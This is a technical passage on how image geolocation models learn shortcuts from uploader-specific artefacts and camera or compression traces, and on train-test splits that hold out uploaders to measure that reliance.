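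Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues tested the second point in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), using images of handwritten digits from several artificial sources. Each source had its own set of watermarks in the last column of pixels. When the sets were larger, networks needed more training data before they began to rely on the watermarks.

Uneven contributions matter too. For a linear network and groups of photos with unrelated average features, Lim and colleagues derived the weight that the network gives to a group's typical features:

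weight = *p* × *m* / (*v* + *p* × *m*²).

Here *p* is the group's share of the data, *m* is the strength of its typical features, and *v* is the average variation within groups. If *m* and *v* are both 1, an uploader with 20% of the photos gets a weight of 0.17, and one with 1% gets 0.01. If each uploader's photos are nearly identical, with *v* = 0.001, the weights are 0.995 and 0.91, so the difference almost disappears. Street-level photos vary a lot within an account, so a few very active uploaders could have a disproportionate influence.

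An obstruction also stays in the same part of the frame. If a red bonnet is common in photos from country A, the average of all that country's photos has a reddish patch at the bottom, while utility poles blur into the background because their position varies. This probably gives the bonnet an advantage early in training. *Position* describes research finding that networks first learn differences between the classes' average inputs and only later learn more complex statistics.

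Bombari and Mondelli used photos of boats and trucks to test how much consistent pixels matter. When they altered the backgrounds to weaken patterns that recurred across images, their models depended less on the background. A fixed cue can also be small. Lim and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits, mostly those from one class, and the parts of the solution that a network learns fastest focused on the patch.

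The shortcuts a network can learn depend partly on its type. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that such a network could not have learned their stars-and-moons shortcut, which depended on position alone. But a bonnet also has a colour and a shape, so a convolutional network can detect it wherever it is.

Street-level sequences contain many similar frames, and the average loss counts each one as a separate photo. Over 100 frames from one drive, the bonnet pushes the network's weight for that feature in the same direction 100 times. Scenery details that vary at random push in both directions and partly cancel, leaving a total of about √100 = 10. Regional cues that continue along the whole road, such as its markings, also add up. If the car is stuck in traffic, though, the whole view repeats and the network can memorise that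 street.

### Larger datasets and pretrained encoders

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that dataset size alone helps, since very large and varied datasets still have systematic biases. More data may therefore not solve the problem, even though a larger collection contains more photos in which the artefact points to the wrong place.

The study by Marty and colleagues gives a more specific answer. They treat training as a form of data compression, in which the best rule has the lowest total cost:

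total cost = bits needed to describe the rule + *N* × extra bits per example.

*N* is the number of training examples, and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. A crude rule gives the shortest total description when *N* is small, but a more accurate one can make up for its own greater length as *N* grows.

In one set of experiments, a network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. When the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue, more data made the network switch from colour to shape. In another set-up, watermarks were harder to learn but made the predictions more accurate, and more data made the network switch from shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another.

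Uploader artefacts could follow either pattern. Suppose that a rule based on recognising uploaders takes 100,000 more bits to describe than one based on regional cues, but saves 0.05 bits per photo. The uploader rule then gives the shorter total description above 2 million photos, and many geolocation datasets are larger than that. A collection will eventually cross this threshold if it grows because the same people upload more, but new uploaders make the rule longer and so raise the threshold. The number of uploaders may therefore matter more than the number of photos. This reasoning extrapolates from small artificial images, and the theory assumes that a model uses one kind of cue at a time, whereas the networks switched gradually.

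Pretrained encoders are a more promising remedy. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex but reliable rules easier to learn. An encoder that already represents vegetation and road markings would remove some of the bonnet's advantage. But it may represent cars just as well, and the model on top still learns from the photo collection which of the encoder's features predict location. Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, and performance on the worst group was still poor when the model on top was large. Hermann and colleagues also found that the availability of the background affected models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

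Gowda and colleagues inserted a frozen block from a pretrained language model between the image encoder and the classifier. Accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose only from 12.5% to 20.2%.

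## Camera and processing traces the eye cannot see

Cropping the bonnet, dashboard and helmet rim out of every photo in a collection still leaves traces of the uploader's camera and software. The lens and sensor affect the remaining view of the road, as does the software that sharpens, resizes and compresses it. Each step changes the pixels slightly and leaves a metadata trace, a signal of the camera or processing that people usually can't see. Photo files also list details such as the camera model and exposure time in text labels called Exif tags. Deleting these tags doesn't remove the traces, which are in the image itself.

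JPEG compression, for example, splits a photo into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and turns each block into 64 coefficients, which describe patterns from coarse to fine. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result. When someone opens the photo, a coefficient of 47 becomes 48 if the number is 6, or 50 if it is 10. Over a whole photo, the coefficients cluster at multiples of the numbers in the table.

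Camera models and firmware versions typically use different tables, according to *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025). The iPhones in that study saved photos in a different file format from the other phones, so its success in telling the phones apart may partly reflect the format. This is a problem for a study of sensors, but a geolocation model could use differences in either the sensor or the file format.

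### Telling single cameras apart

Forensic analysts can identify the individual camera, even among cameras of the same model. As Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, explains, small manufacturing flaws make each point on a sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The pattern is stable over time, and it affects every photo in roughly this way:

photo = ideal image × (1 + *K*) + other noise,

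where *K* is the camera's fixed pattern. To estimate *K*, an analyst filters the noise out of several photos from one camera, subtracts each filtered photo from its original and combines the remainders. The scenes differ, so what is left of them mostly cancels out, while *K* adds up. The analyst then checks how well the remainder of a new photo correlates with *K*.

The method works on the kind of photos that geolocation models train on. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) used over a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras. Kirchner reports that the test matched 97.62% of photos to the right camera, with about one false alarm in 42,000 comparisons. The pattern can also survive uploading. In *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2022), Bertini, Sharma and Montesi could still use it after sending pictures through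 thirteen social networks.

Heavy image processing in modern phones has made the method less reliable. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones and found that phones of the same model share part of the pattern. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, the standard score detected only 11.2% of true matches at a false-positive rate of 5%. Subtracting the average score for other phones of the same model and software version raised this to 93.8%. The result suggests that the individual pattern survives, although it comes from only four phones and the method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

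But a geolocation model probably can't make much use of this pattern. Rouhi, Bertini and Montesi (2021), in *No Matter What Images You Share, You Can Probably Be Fingerprinted Anyway*, sorted photos by the phone that took them after shrinking the extracted noise to various sizes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their score was 0.91 at 1024 × 1024 pixels, 0.57 at 256 × 256 and 0.17 at 128 × 128. Many image encoders shrink photos to 224 × 224. The pattern also has to line up with the sensor, and developers often crop training images at random, which shifts it. Kirchner knew of no neural network trained end to end that could identify individual devices at scale.

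Researchers differ on how easily the sensor pattern can be removed. *Beyond PRNU* (2021) says that simple low-pass filtering, which smooths away fine detail, removes it easily, while Kirchner considers removal difficult. The answer may depend on how much damage to the photo is acceptable. The pattern shows that a photo can contain enough information to identify a single device. But an encoder that shrinks a 4,000-pixel photo to 224 pixels loses most of the fine detail, so a geolocation model is more likely to pick up coarser traces, such as compression or the way a manufacturer's software renders colour.

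### What pretrained encoders record about the camera

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 pretrained encoders for these coarser traces. Some were trained to classify labelled images, some were self-supervised (trained without labels to match altered versions of the same image), and the rest were vision-language encoders such as CLIP. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict a photo's settings from the encoder's vector.

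To test for processing traces, researchers gave each photo a random setting. There were six JPEG settings (17% accuracy by chance) and three levels each of sharpening and resizing (33%). The JPEG settings ranged in quality from 75 to 95, where differences are hard to see. Using the best vision-language encoders, the researchers predicted the JPEG, sharpening and resizing settings of ImageNet photos with more than 80% accuracy. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to predict, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% expected by chance.

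To study traces of the camera itself, the researchers needed real photos with Exif tags. They collected 356,459 from Flickr, with at most ten per user per month, and called the dataset FlickrExif. The classifier could have inferred the camera from the subject, since people who photograph birds tend to use long lenses. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each image, leaving only a thin border, and put all of each photographer's images in either the training set or the test set.

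Random guessing among the nine camera manufacturers would be about 11% accurate. Every vision-language encoder exceeded 20% and some passed 30%, while no self-supervised encoder reached that level. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed the mask, which they attributed to a correlation between cameras and subjects. Part of the increase could also come from the additional pixels that carry the trace.

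An accuracy of 30% is too low to identify a camera reliably, but a weak trace can still change which photos an encoder treats as similar. For one version of CLIP, 70.0% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device, either a smartphone or a conventional camera. The lowest figure among six encoders was 53.1%. These photos were unmasked, so some of this may be because people photograph different things with phones than with cameras.

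A second dataset, PairCams, rules out that explanation. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photo of a pair, an encoder had to rank the other first among the images in a database. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of device as the query than when they came from the other type. One encoder fell from near-perfect accuracy to below 85%. In retrieval-based geolocation, a photo of the wrong road taken with the same camera as the query could therefore outrank a photo of the right road taken with a different camera.

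The harm a trace does depends on how it correlates with the correct answer. Ramos and colleagues also classified ImageNet photos by their nearest neighbours, and accuracy was typically only slightly below normal when they assigned processing settings at random. For certain encoders, it changed much more when all the photos of the correct class shared the query's setting, or when all the other photos did. In a collection from many uploaders, traces are correlated with location because each uploader brings one camera to a few places.

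### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues could not say why encoders pick up these traces. An overlapping team took up the question: Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that the encoders learned them as shortcuts, because cameras and processing correlate with subjects in the training data. They used three measures:

- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the camera or processing setting from an encoder's vector.
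- **Semantic prediction** is how accurately the nearest neighbours of a photo identify the object in it.
- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the gap in accuracy between a case where the trace points to the right answer and one where it points to a wrong answer. A gap of zero means that the trace has no influence.

The distinction between metadata prediction and distraction is important, since a vector can contain a trace that has little effect on the final answer.

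The researchers measured the correlation between JPEG settings and object classes using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for two unrelated labels to 1 when one label determines the other. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k contained more metadata information and were more easily distracted. But both values are low, and the collections differ in much more than compression, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

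A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. The researchers combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. The correlation between setting and class, measured by Cramér's V, is then roughly *p*, so they could vary it from 0 to 1 without changing what the photos show.

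With no correlation, networks trained on these images barely encoded the JPEG settings, even less than a network trained on the original ImageNet did. As the correlation rose, the networks predicted the metadata better and were more distracted by it. They also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the researchers had manipulated only compression. They seem to have learned to pick up low-level signals in general.

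Accuracy on objects fell noticeably on the original test set once the correlation was strong. But when the researchers compressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with the correlation. The problem would be missed if only the second score were reported, and it can be missed in the same way on a geolocation benchmark whose training and test photos share uploaders.

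Tying all the images of some classes to a compression label seemed to have a stronger effect than tying some of the images of every class. The first case resembles a country whose photos all come from one account. All the networks, which have five blocks of layers, contained strong metadata information after the second block. This information declined in the deeper blocks of the network trained on the original images, but continued to grow in the one trained with a strong correlation between metadata and class, where it helped predict the class.

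Camera settings had a similar effect on models trained on captions. The researchers took about 40 million images with Exif tags from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. Photos of football, for instance, tended to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. They made three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The middle subset was a random sample.

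Networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation were the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising objects, while those trained on the subset with the weakest were the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least affected. The results for metadata prediction were less clear. Selecting images this way also changes which photos a network is trained on, so the experiment is less controlled than the compression one, but each topic made up a similar share of all three subsets.

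For comparison, the red bonnet that appears in 30% of photos from country A and 1% from country B has a Cramér's V of 0.40 with the country. Cramér's V depends on the number of categories, so the values are only loosely comparable. Even so, one active uploader can plausibly create a correlation far stronger than the natural one between compression and objects in ImageNet.

### Training encoders to ignore the traces

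Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on models trained with natural correlations. One was to alter the images during training, a technique known as augmentation. Blurring the images made networks less sensitive to processing but had little effect on traces of the camera. The best results came from combining three changes:

1. Colour jitter randomly varies properties such as brightness and saturation, so a manufacturer's typical colours become a less reliable cue.
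2. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and so weakens the fine patterns left by compression and sharpening.
3. Conversion to greyscale removes colour from some images altogether.

DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that is among the least sensitive to metadata, uses the same set of changes. Ramos and colleagues had already tested these changes on a CLIP-style encoder, where they greatly reduced how accurately processing could be predicted but had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera traces.

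The other remedy works on an encoder that has finished training. It adds a linear layer that turns each vector into a new one of the same length, and sets this layer against a linear classifier that tries to predict the metadata. The steps are as follows:

1. Recompress ImageNet photos with known JPEG settings, so that each one has a metadata label. No information about the original camera is necessary.
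2. Freeze the new layer and train the classifier to predict the JPEG setting from its output.
3. Freeze the classifier and train the layer. One part of the loss keeps each new vector close to the original. Another pushes apart the vectors of photos with the same setting, and a third rewards the layer when the classifier gives every setting equal probability.
4. Repeat the two training steps ten times, so that the classifier can look for whatever information is left.

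The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet-1k. The first four rows are accuracies in per cent, and the last three are gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | No remedy | Augmentation | Linear layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG setting (chance 16.7) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Predicting resizing (chance 33.3) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 |
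| Predicting camera manufacturer (chance 11.1) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Recognising objects | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and of the camera. This helps with uploader artefacts because developers rarely know every step a photo went through. Even with both remedies, however, a linear classifier still predicts the camera's manufacturer well above chance, and a more complex model might recover more.

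If the traces are shortcuts, removing them should help most on unfamiliar kinds of images. Augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.2% to 45.0% on photos with added defects such as noise, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of the gain on sketches may come from training on greyscale images, which look more like sketches. That explanation doesn't apply to the linear layer, which also improved accuracy in many cases, most of all for the encoders most sensitive to metadata. It sometimes lowered accuracy for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2.

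Augmentation could reduce performance more in geolocation than in object recognition, where ResNet-50 lost roughly one point. Converting an image to greyscale leaves a dog recognisable but removes the colour that makes South Africa's yellow road lines a regional cue. Strong blur could also erase the text on a distant road sign.

### From cameras to uploaders

These encoder experiments concern cameras, processing and objects. The closest link to uploaders and places comes from Jiang and colleagues, who studied how two retrieval methods rank street-level photos in a database. For each test photo, they paired images by the same uploader with images by other people at about the same distance from the true location. They also used DINOv2 to measure how similar each image looked to the test photo.

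When both images in a pair were equally similar, the simpler method still ranked the uploader's own image higher in about 56% of pairs, and the other method, G3, did so in about 55%. A stranger's photo needed a similarity score 0.06 to 0.08 higher to rank equally well. G3's encoder was trained only on Flickr photos, none of them from these Mapillary uploaders, so it can't have memorised their pictures.

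Metadata traces would explain this preference well. DINOv2 is relatively insensitive to them, so two images can have the same DINOv2 score even if only one came from the same camera as the test photo. But the score may also miss other features an uploader's photos share, such as the height at which the camera was mounted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the camera itself.

A geolocation model wouldn't have to identify a single device to benefit from a trace. Suppose a country supplies 1% of a collection, and 80% of its photos come from one account whose dashcam uses an unusual compression setting. If the same setting appears in 2% of photos from elsewhere, the probability that a photo with that setting comes from the country is

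(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.29.

The trace has raised the probability from 1% to 29%, although most photos with that setting come from other countries.

Combinations of traces could be more specific. Loison and colleagues grouped iPhone 17 Pro Max photos by resolution, lens, software version and the set of Exif tags present. Among users with enough photos, they found 48 combinations, 42 of which each belonged to only one user. This shows how much photos can vary between owners of the same phone, though not all of these differences affect the pixels.

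The size of the effect in geolocation is still unknown. Without any mitigation, camera type changed ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, but no uploader in its training data photographed only one or two classes of object. Cameras probably correlate much more strongly with places than with object classes, although some of that correlation may be genuine evidence of location, for instance if a phone brand sells mainly in one region.

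Hiding the bonnet could make camera and processing traces more influential. Stojnić and colleagues found that suppressing one metadata trace also weakened others, but earlier research they cite found that reducing one kind of bias amplified others. Their experiments didn't include visible obstructions. A model trained on images with the bonnet hidden may therefore learn more from the scenery, or it may learn to recognise the same uploader by the camera.

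## Measuring reliance by holding out uploaders and places

Researchers can measure how much a geolocation model relies on uploader artefacts without knowing which artefacts it uses. They compare its score on photos from uploaders who were absent from the training data with its score on photos from uploaders who were included. The bonnet, the mounting height and the compression setting all change with the uploader, so the difference in score reflects their combined effect. But new uploaders usually also bring photos of new places, and either change can lower the score.

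### What each kind of split leaves in both sets

When photos are split at random, the model is almost never tested on an uploader it hasn't seen in training. Suppose each photo has a 10% chance of going into the test set. If a test photo's uploader contributed five photos, the probability that the other four are also in the test set is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. For an uploader with dozens of photos, it is practically zero. The model has therefore nearly always trained on other photos with the same bonnet, and its test score includes whatever it gained from them.

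Other ways of dividing the data remove some of this overlap:

| Unit of the split | Same drive in both sets? | Same uploader in both sets? | Same place in both sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distance | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Uploader | No | No | Often |
| Uploader and distance | No | No | No |

A split by sequence stops a model from matching a test photo to the frame taken a second earlier, but the training set may still include images from the same car's drive the next day. Spatial separation, a minimum distance between every training image and every test image, stops the model from using a street it memorised in training. But two frames taken 50 km apart on the same drive can still end up in opposite sets.

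An uploader-disjoint split, in which no uploader appears in both the training and test sets, prevents the model from matching a test photo to training photos from the same drive or car. The training set can still contain other people's photos of the same street, so the model may still succeed by remembering the place. If the split also requires a minimum distance between training and test photos, the model has to rely mostly on regional cues. Even then, it can use artefacts that many uploaders share, such as a common phone's compression setting, or those of a person who has an account in each set.

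### The uploader gap

The uploader gap puts a number on this reliance:

uploader gap = accuracy on seen uploaders − accuracy on unseen uploaders.

An uploader counts as seen if the training set, or the database that a retrieval method searches, contains any of their photos. The plain gap exaggerates the effect of artefacts, because a seen uploader's training photos often show the same neighbourhood as the test photo. A two-by-two design separates recognising the uploader from remembering the place. These accuracies are invented:

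| | Training photos nearby | No training photos nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader seen | 85% | 62% |
| Uploader unseen | 68% | 48% |

In the right-hand column, the model has seen no photos of the place in training, so the 14-point difference comes from the uploader. In the bottom row, the uploader is always new, and the 20-point difference comes from remembering places. A random split would give a score close to 85%, but the score to expect on strangers' photos of places not covered in training is 48%. Uploader artefacts such as car bonnets don't explain all of that 37-point difference, because some of it comes from remembering places.

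The test photos in the top right cell should be too far from any training photo for the model to have memorised the street, but still within the uploader's usual country. Suppose the driver with the red bonnet, whose training photos all show Kenya, takes a trip to Uganda. A model that relies on the bonnet will place the Ugandan photos in Kenya. Photos like these lower the accuracy on seen uploaders, and enough of them could shrink the gap to zero or make it negative, even though the model relies heavily on the uploader. Photos from trips abroad are useful for a separate count of how often the model wrongly answers with the uploader's home country.

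The photos in the four cells may also differ in difficulty. Prolific uploaders might have better cameras or drive on roads with more signs. The best way to control for this is to keep the test photos the same and change the training data. Researchers train the model once with other photos by the test uploaders and once without them, using the same number of training photos each time. This takes little compute for a retrieval method, which only needs a smaller database, but any other model must be retrained for every cell.

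### How OpenStreetView-5M separates its images

OpenStreetView-5M applies two of these rules, sequence and distance. Astruc and colleagues started from the 1.8 billion images on Mapillary, divided the world into squares of 100 × 100 metres and picked one image at random from each. They then sampled from these, weighting each image by *d*^(−0.75), where *d* is the density of images around it. An area with 16 times the image density of another therefore supplies only about twice as many images. Finally, they deleted every test image within 1 km of a training image or in the same sequence as one. The resulting official split has 4.9 million training images and 210,122 test images.

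The 1 km rule exists because a test on familiar streets could merely measure whether a model recognises places. The sequence rule is meant to address shortcuts such as the duct tape in Ghana. The dataset's creators knew this rule was incomplete, because when they built the dataset they lacked the metadata to separate images that the same user had uploaded on different days. The released files name each image's uploader, since Mapillary's licence requires attribution, so other researchers can now group the images by uploader.

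Astruc and colleagues also tested their models with other minimum distances. One method used StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to geolocation, to find the most similar training photo and copied its location. That method's Geoscore fell from 3,952 with no minimum distance to 3,597 with 1 km. The Geoscore of their best trained model fell from 3,852 to 3,361, and its average error grew from 1,191 km to 1,814 km.

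These drops of 355 and 491 points are not uploader gaps, because the scores are averages over different photos. The researchers varied the test set, which had 488,000 images with no minimum distance, 210,000 at 1 km and 107,000 at 5 km. The images that the 1 km rule excludes come from places with training images close by, and the model may have memorised those places. They may also be easier for other reasons, for instance if more of them show towns with readable signs.

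Astruc and colleagues define the alternative test sets only by their radius, and they also don't say whether the rule keeping sequences separate still applied at 0 metres. If it didn't, some of the extra points came from neighbouring frames of the same drive.

Familiarity with the uploader, however, hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues looked up the account behind each image and found that 98.24% of the official test images come from uploaders who also appear in the training set, so removing the 1 km rule could have raised that share by less than two percentage points. A much larger distance wouldn't have removed most of this overlap either, since 86.90% of the few test images at least 100 km from every training image still have a familiar uploader.

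### Separating the uploaders as well

To measure the uploader gap, Jiang and colleagues made a new train-test split of OpenStreetView-5M. They chose test uploaders one at a time, favouring those who filled the most of each country's quota while wasting the fewest images. They then removed these uploaders from the training set, along with any remaining image within 1 km of a test image. The new training set had 4,020,558 images, 18% fewer than the official one. As a control, they drew the same number of images at random from the official training set.

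They tested three methods on the same 126,972 images each time. PLONK learns a probability distribution over locations, nearest-neighbour search copies the location of the most similar photo, and the third method is a classifier that chooses a map cell. The table shows the percentage of photos that each placed in the right country:

| Method | Official training set | Random control | No shared uploaders |
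|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 72.7 | 73.2 | 46.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 70.1 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Cell classifier | 60.5 | 59.3 | 20.3 |

The smaller training set made almost no difference by itself, but separating the uploaders lowered accuracy by 27 to 39 percentage points. In all three conditions, every test image is more than 1 km from the training images, so the comparison corresponds to the right-hand column of the two-by-two design, with "nearby" meaning within 1 km. The new training set was not worse in general, since accuracy on test images whose uploaders stayed in it was 0.3 to 2.0 points higher than with the control.

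Geography could still explain part of the drop, because removing an uploader sometimes removes the only photos of a district. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 95,303 test images whose map cell still contained training images, and the drops were only slightly smaller, at 25 to 36 points. This check doesn't guarantee equal coverage, because a cell counted even if only one training image remained.

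The search results are more convincing. For 62,915 test photos, the closest match was by the same uploader. Replacing it with the closest match by anyone else reduced country accuracy on these photos from 93% to 48%. In 71% of these cases, the database had someone else's photo within 50 km of the true location, but the new match was that close in only 3%.

Distant matches also suggest that the method relies on cues tied to the uploader. Some of the best matches were 200 to 1,000 km from the test photo, too far for both to show the same street. The test photo's uploader had taken 45% of these, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the method had ignored the uploader when choosing among photos at such distances.

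Nearest-neighbour search lost 1,316 Geoscore points when the uploaders were new. In the test by Astruc and colleagues, it lost 355 points when training photos had to be at least 1 km from the test photos. Both tests used StreetCLIP, but their test photos differ, and the new-uploader split also thins out coverage beyond 1 km. Though rough, the comparison suggests that a familiar uploader was worth considerably more to this method than training photos within 1 km.

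The uploader gap also changes which method ranks first. On a sample of 5,000 test images, PLONK led with the official training set, and the general model Gemini-3.8-Flash came fourth. With new uploaders, PLONK fell to fourth and Gemini, whose score stayed at 66%, rose to first. The official ranking is therefore misleading about which model most threatens privacy, since a stranger's holiday photo is unlikely to come from an account in the training set.

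Scores on the official split have continued to rise. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that reaches a Geoscore of 4,129 and identifies the correct country for 83.5% of the test images. The system was trained and tested on the official split, so it is unclear how much of this performance would remain on images from new uploaders.

### Copies, uploaders and difficulty on Flickr

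Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on YFCC4k, where they could also separate the effect of duplicate photos. The usual database for this benchmark contains 467 of the test photos. GeoRanker, which finds similar photos and then ranks possible locations, placed 32.7% of the test photos within 1 km when it used the full database. This fell to 25.1% when the researchers deleted the duplicates, along with some random photos to keep the database sizes equal. It fell to 12.1% when they removed all photos by the test uploaders. Duplicates therefore accounted for at most about 8 percentage points, and other photos by the same people for about 13.

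The true uploader gap is probably larger, because only the database changed. The encoder that finds similar photos and the part of GeoRanker that ranks locations had already trained on photos by the same uploaders.

The researchers also compared seen and unseen uploaders without changing the database, using Gemini to adjust for photo difficulty. On 2,644 photos by seen uploaders, GeoRanker was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than Gemini at 1 km. On 1,425 photos by unseen uploaders, it was 9.5 points less accurate. Gemini doesn't use the database, so both systems should have done worse if the unseen uploaders' photos were merely harder.

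This adjustment assumes that Gemini is equally unfamiliar with both sets of uploaders, although *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that general models may have trained on public benchmark images. A general model may also have an uploader gap of its own, even though its score stays constant when researchers change the database.

### Earlier practice with Flickr photos

The earliest worldwide test already held out uploaders. In *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, Hays and Efros (2015) describe building the IM2GPS test set from 400 random photos in a Flickr collection of about 6.5 million. They discarded unsuitable ones, such as abstract pictures and photos with recognisable people, which left 237. They then removed all other photos by the same photographers from the database to make it independent of the test set. Their simplest method, a nearest-neighbour search, located 16% of the test photos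 to within 200 km.

The Placing Task, an annual contest in locating Flickr photos and videos at the MediaEval workshops, adopted the rule later. The 2013 edition had about 8.5 million photos for development and up to 262,000 for testing. *Working Notes for the Placing Task at MediaEval 2013* (Hauff, Thomee and Trevisiol, 2013) reports that no user appeared in both sets, whereas earlier editions had usually allowed this overlap. The organisers considered the separation more realistic because it represents people who have never added a location to any of their photos.

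However, the split covered only the data the organisers supplied. Each team could submit five attempts, and three of these could use any outside data except the test items themselves, so a team could in principle have collected other photos by the test users. An uploader-disjoint benchmark therefore also needs a rule about outside data.

Contest results suggest how much a user's other photos help to locate an item. Kordopatis-Zilos, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris (2017), in *Geotagging Text Content With Language Models and Feature Mining*, report that the 2014 winner used the places where each uploader had been in the previous 24 hours and located 44.1% of items within 1 km. In 2015, the best entry based on text reached 27.3%, and the best based on images alone reached 5.2%. The two years used different test sets, so these figures are only loosely comparable.

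Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues left such histories out of their own system because they are available only in limited situations. They also excluded every item by a test user from their training data, to avoid misleading results. Their method predicts location from tags and titles, where a word that only one person uses is the equivalent of a car bonnet in a photo. They deleted all such words, which shrank the vocabulary by up to 87%. They calculated how strongly a word indicates a place by counting the people who had used it there, so a user who applied the same tag to a thousand photos of one street had no more influence than a user who applied it to one.

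The same group had earlier addressed the influence of prolific uploaders on test scores in Kordopatis-Zilos, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris (2016), *In-depth Exploration of Geotagging Performance using Sampling Strategies on YFCC100M*. One of its strategies, user-uniform sampling, gives each uploader equal weight in the test set. This prevents a few accounts from dominating the average, but the test set can still include uploaders the model saw in training. The average also now measures how well a system does for the average uploader rather than for the average photo.

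Despite these precedents, shared uploaders became common again, partly because researchers combined test sets with new training sets. Jiang and colleagues note that the original training data for YFCC4k and Im2GPS3k contained none of the test photographers. Most later systems trained on MP-16, which excludes the photographers of Im2GPS3k but not those of YFCC4k. As a result, 75% of YFCC4k's test photos come from uploaders who also appear in MP-16, while none of Im2GPS3k's do. Because uploader overlap depends on both the training and test sets, researchers have to check it for every new combination.

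Recent systems train on much larger sets of Flickr photos, which can undo the separation between training and test uploaders even for Im2GPS3k. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their system on 44 million Flickr photos. They describe removing the test photos of both benchmarks, but not other photos by the same uploaders. They add that some earlier systems left the test photos in, which may have inflated those systems' scores.

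### New camera sites and new hospitals

Two studies from 2018 made tests of this kind well known outside geolocation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. Each site has its own unchanging background, much as each uploader's pictures show the same car bonnet. They trained the network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from new sites. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

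Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at sites seen in training and 20% at new sites. The background therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless the strip left around the animal was enough to cause it. New sites also differ in lighting and mix of species, just as new uploaders tend to photograph different places.

The problem persisted with many more sites. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included data from 323 camera traps in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks used to compare training methods. A network trained in the ordinary way had a macro F1 score, which weights all species equally, of 47 at sites in its training data and 31 at new ones.

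The pneumonia example with the metal token comes from the other study, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They used X-rays from three hospital systems and measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random scan without it. A model trained on two of the systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from those two and 0.82 on patients from the third.

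About 34% of the scans from one training system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking scans by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. This is the medical equivalent of locating a photo by recognising only its uploader. But testing on a new source doesn't always expose a shortcut. Performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in only three of the study's five comparisons.

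Some of the same researchers later kept the hospital the same and balanced the test data instead. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.78 for detecting fractures on an ordinary test set. The AUC was 0.52, close to chance, when they selected test images so that fractures were no longer associated with patient details or how the hospital had taken the scan. For uploaders who work in several countries, a geolocation test could similarly include equal numbers of each person's photos from each country.

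### How many independent photos a test contains

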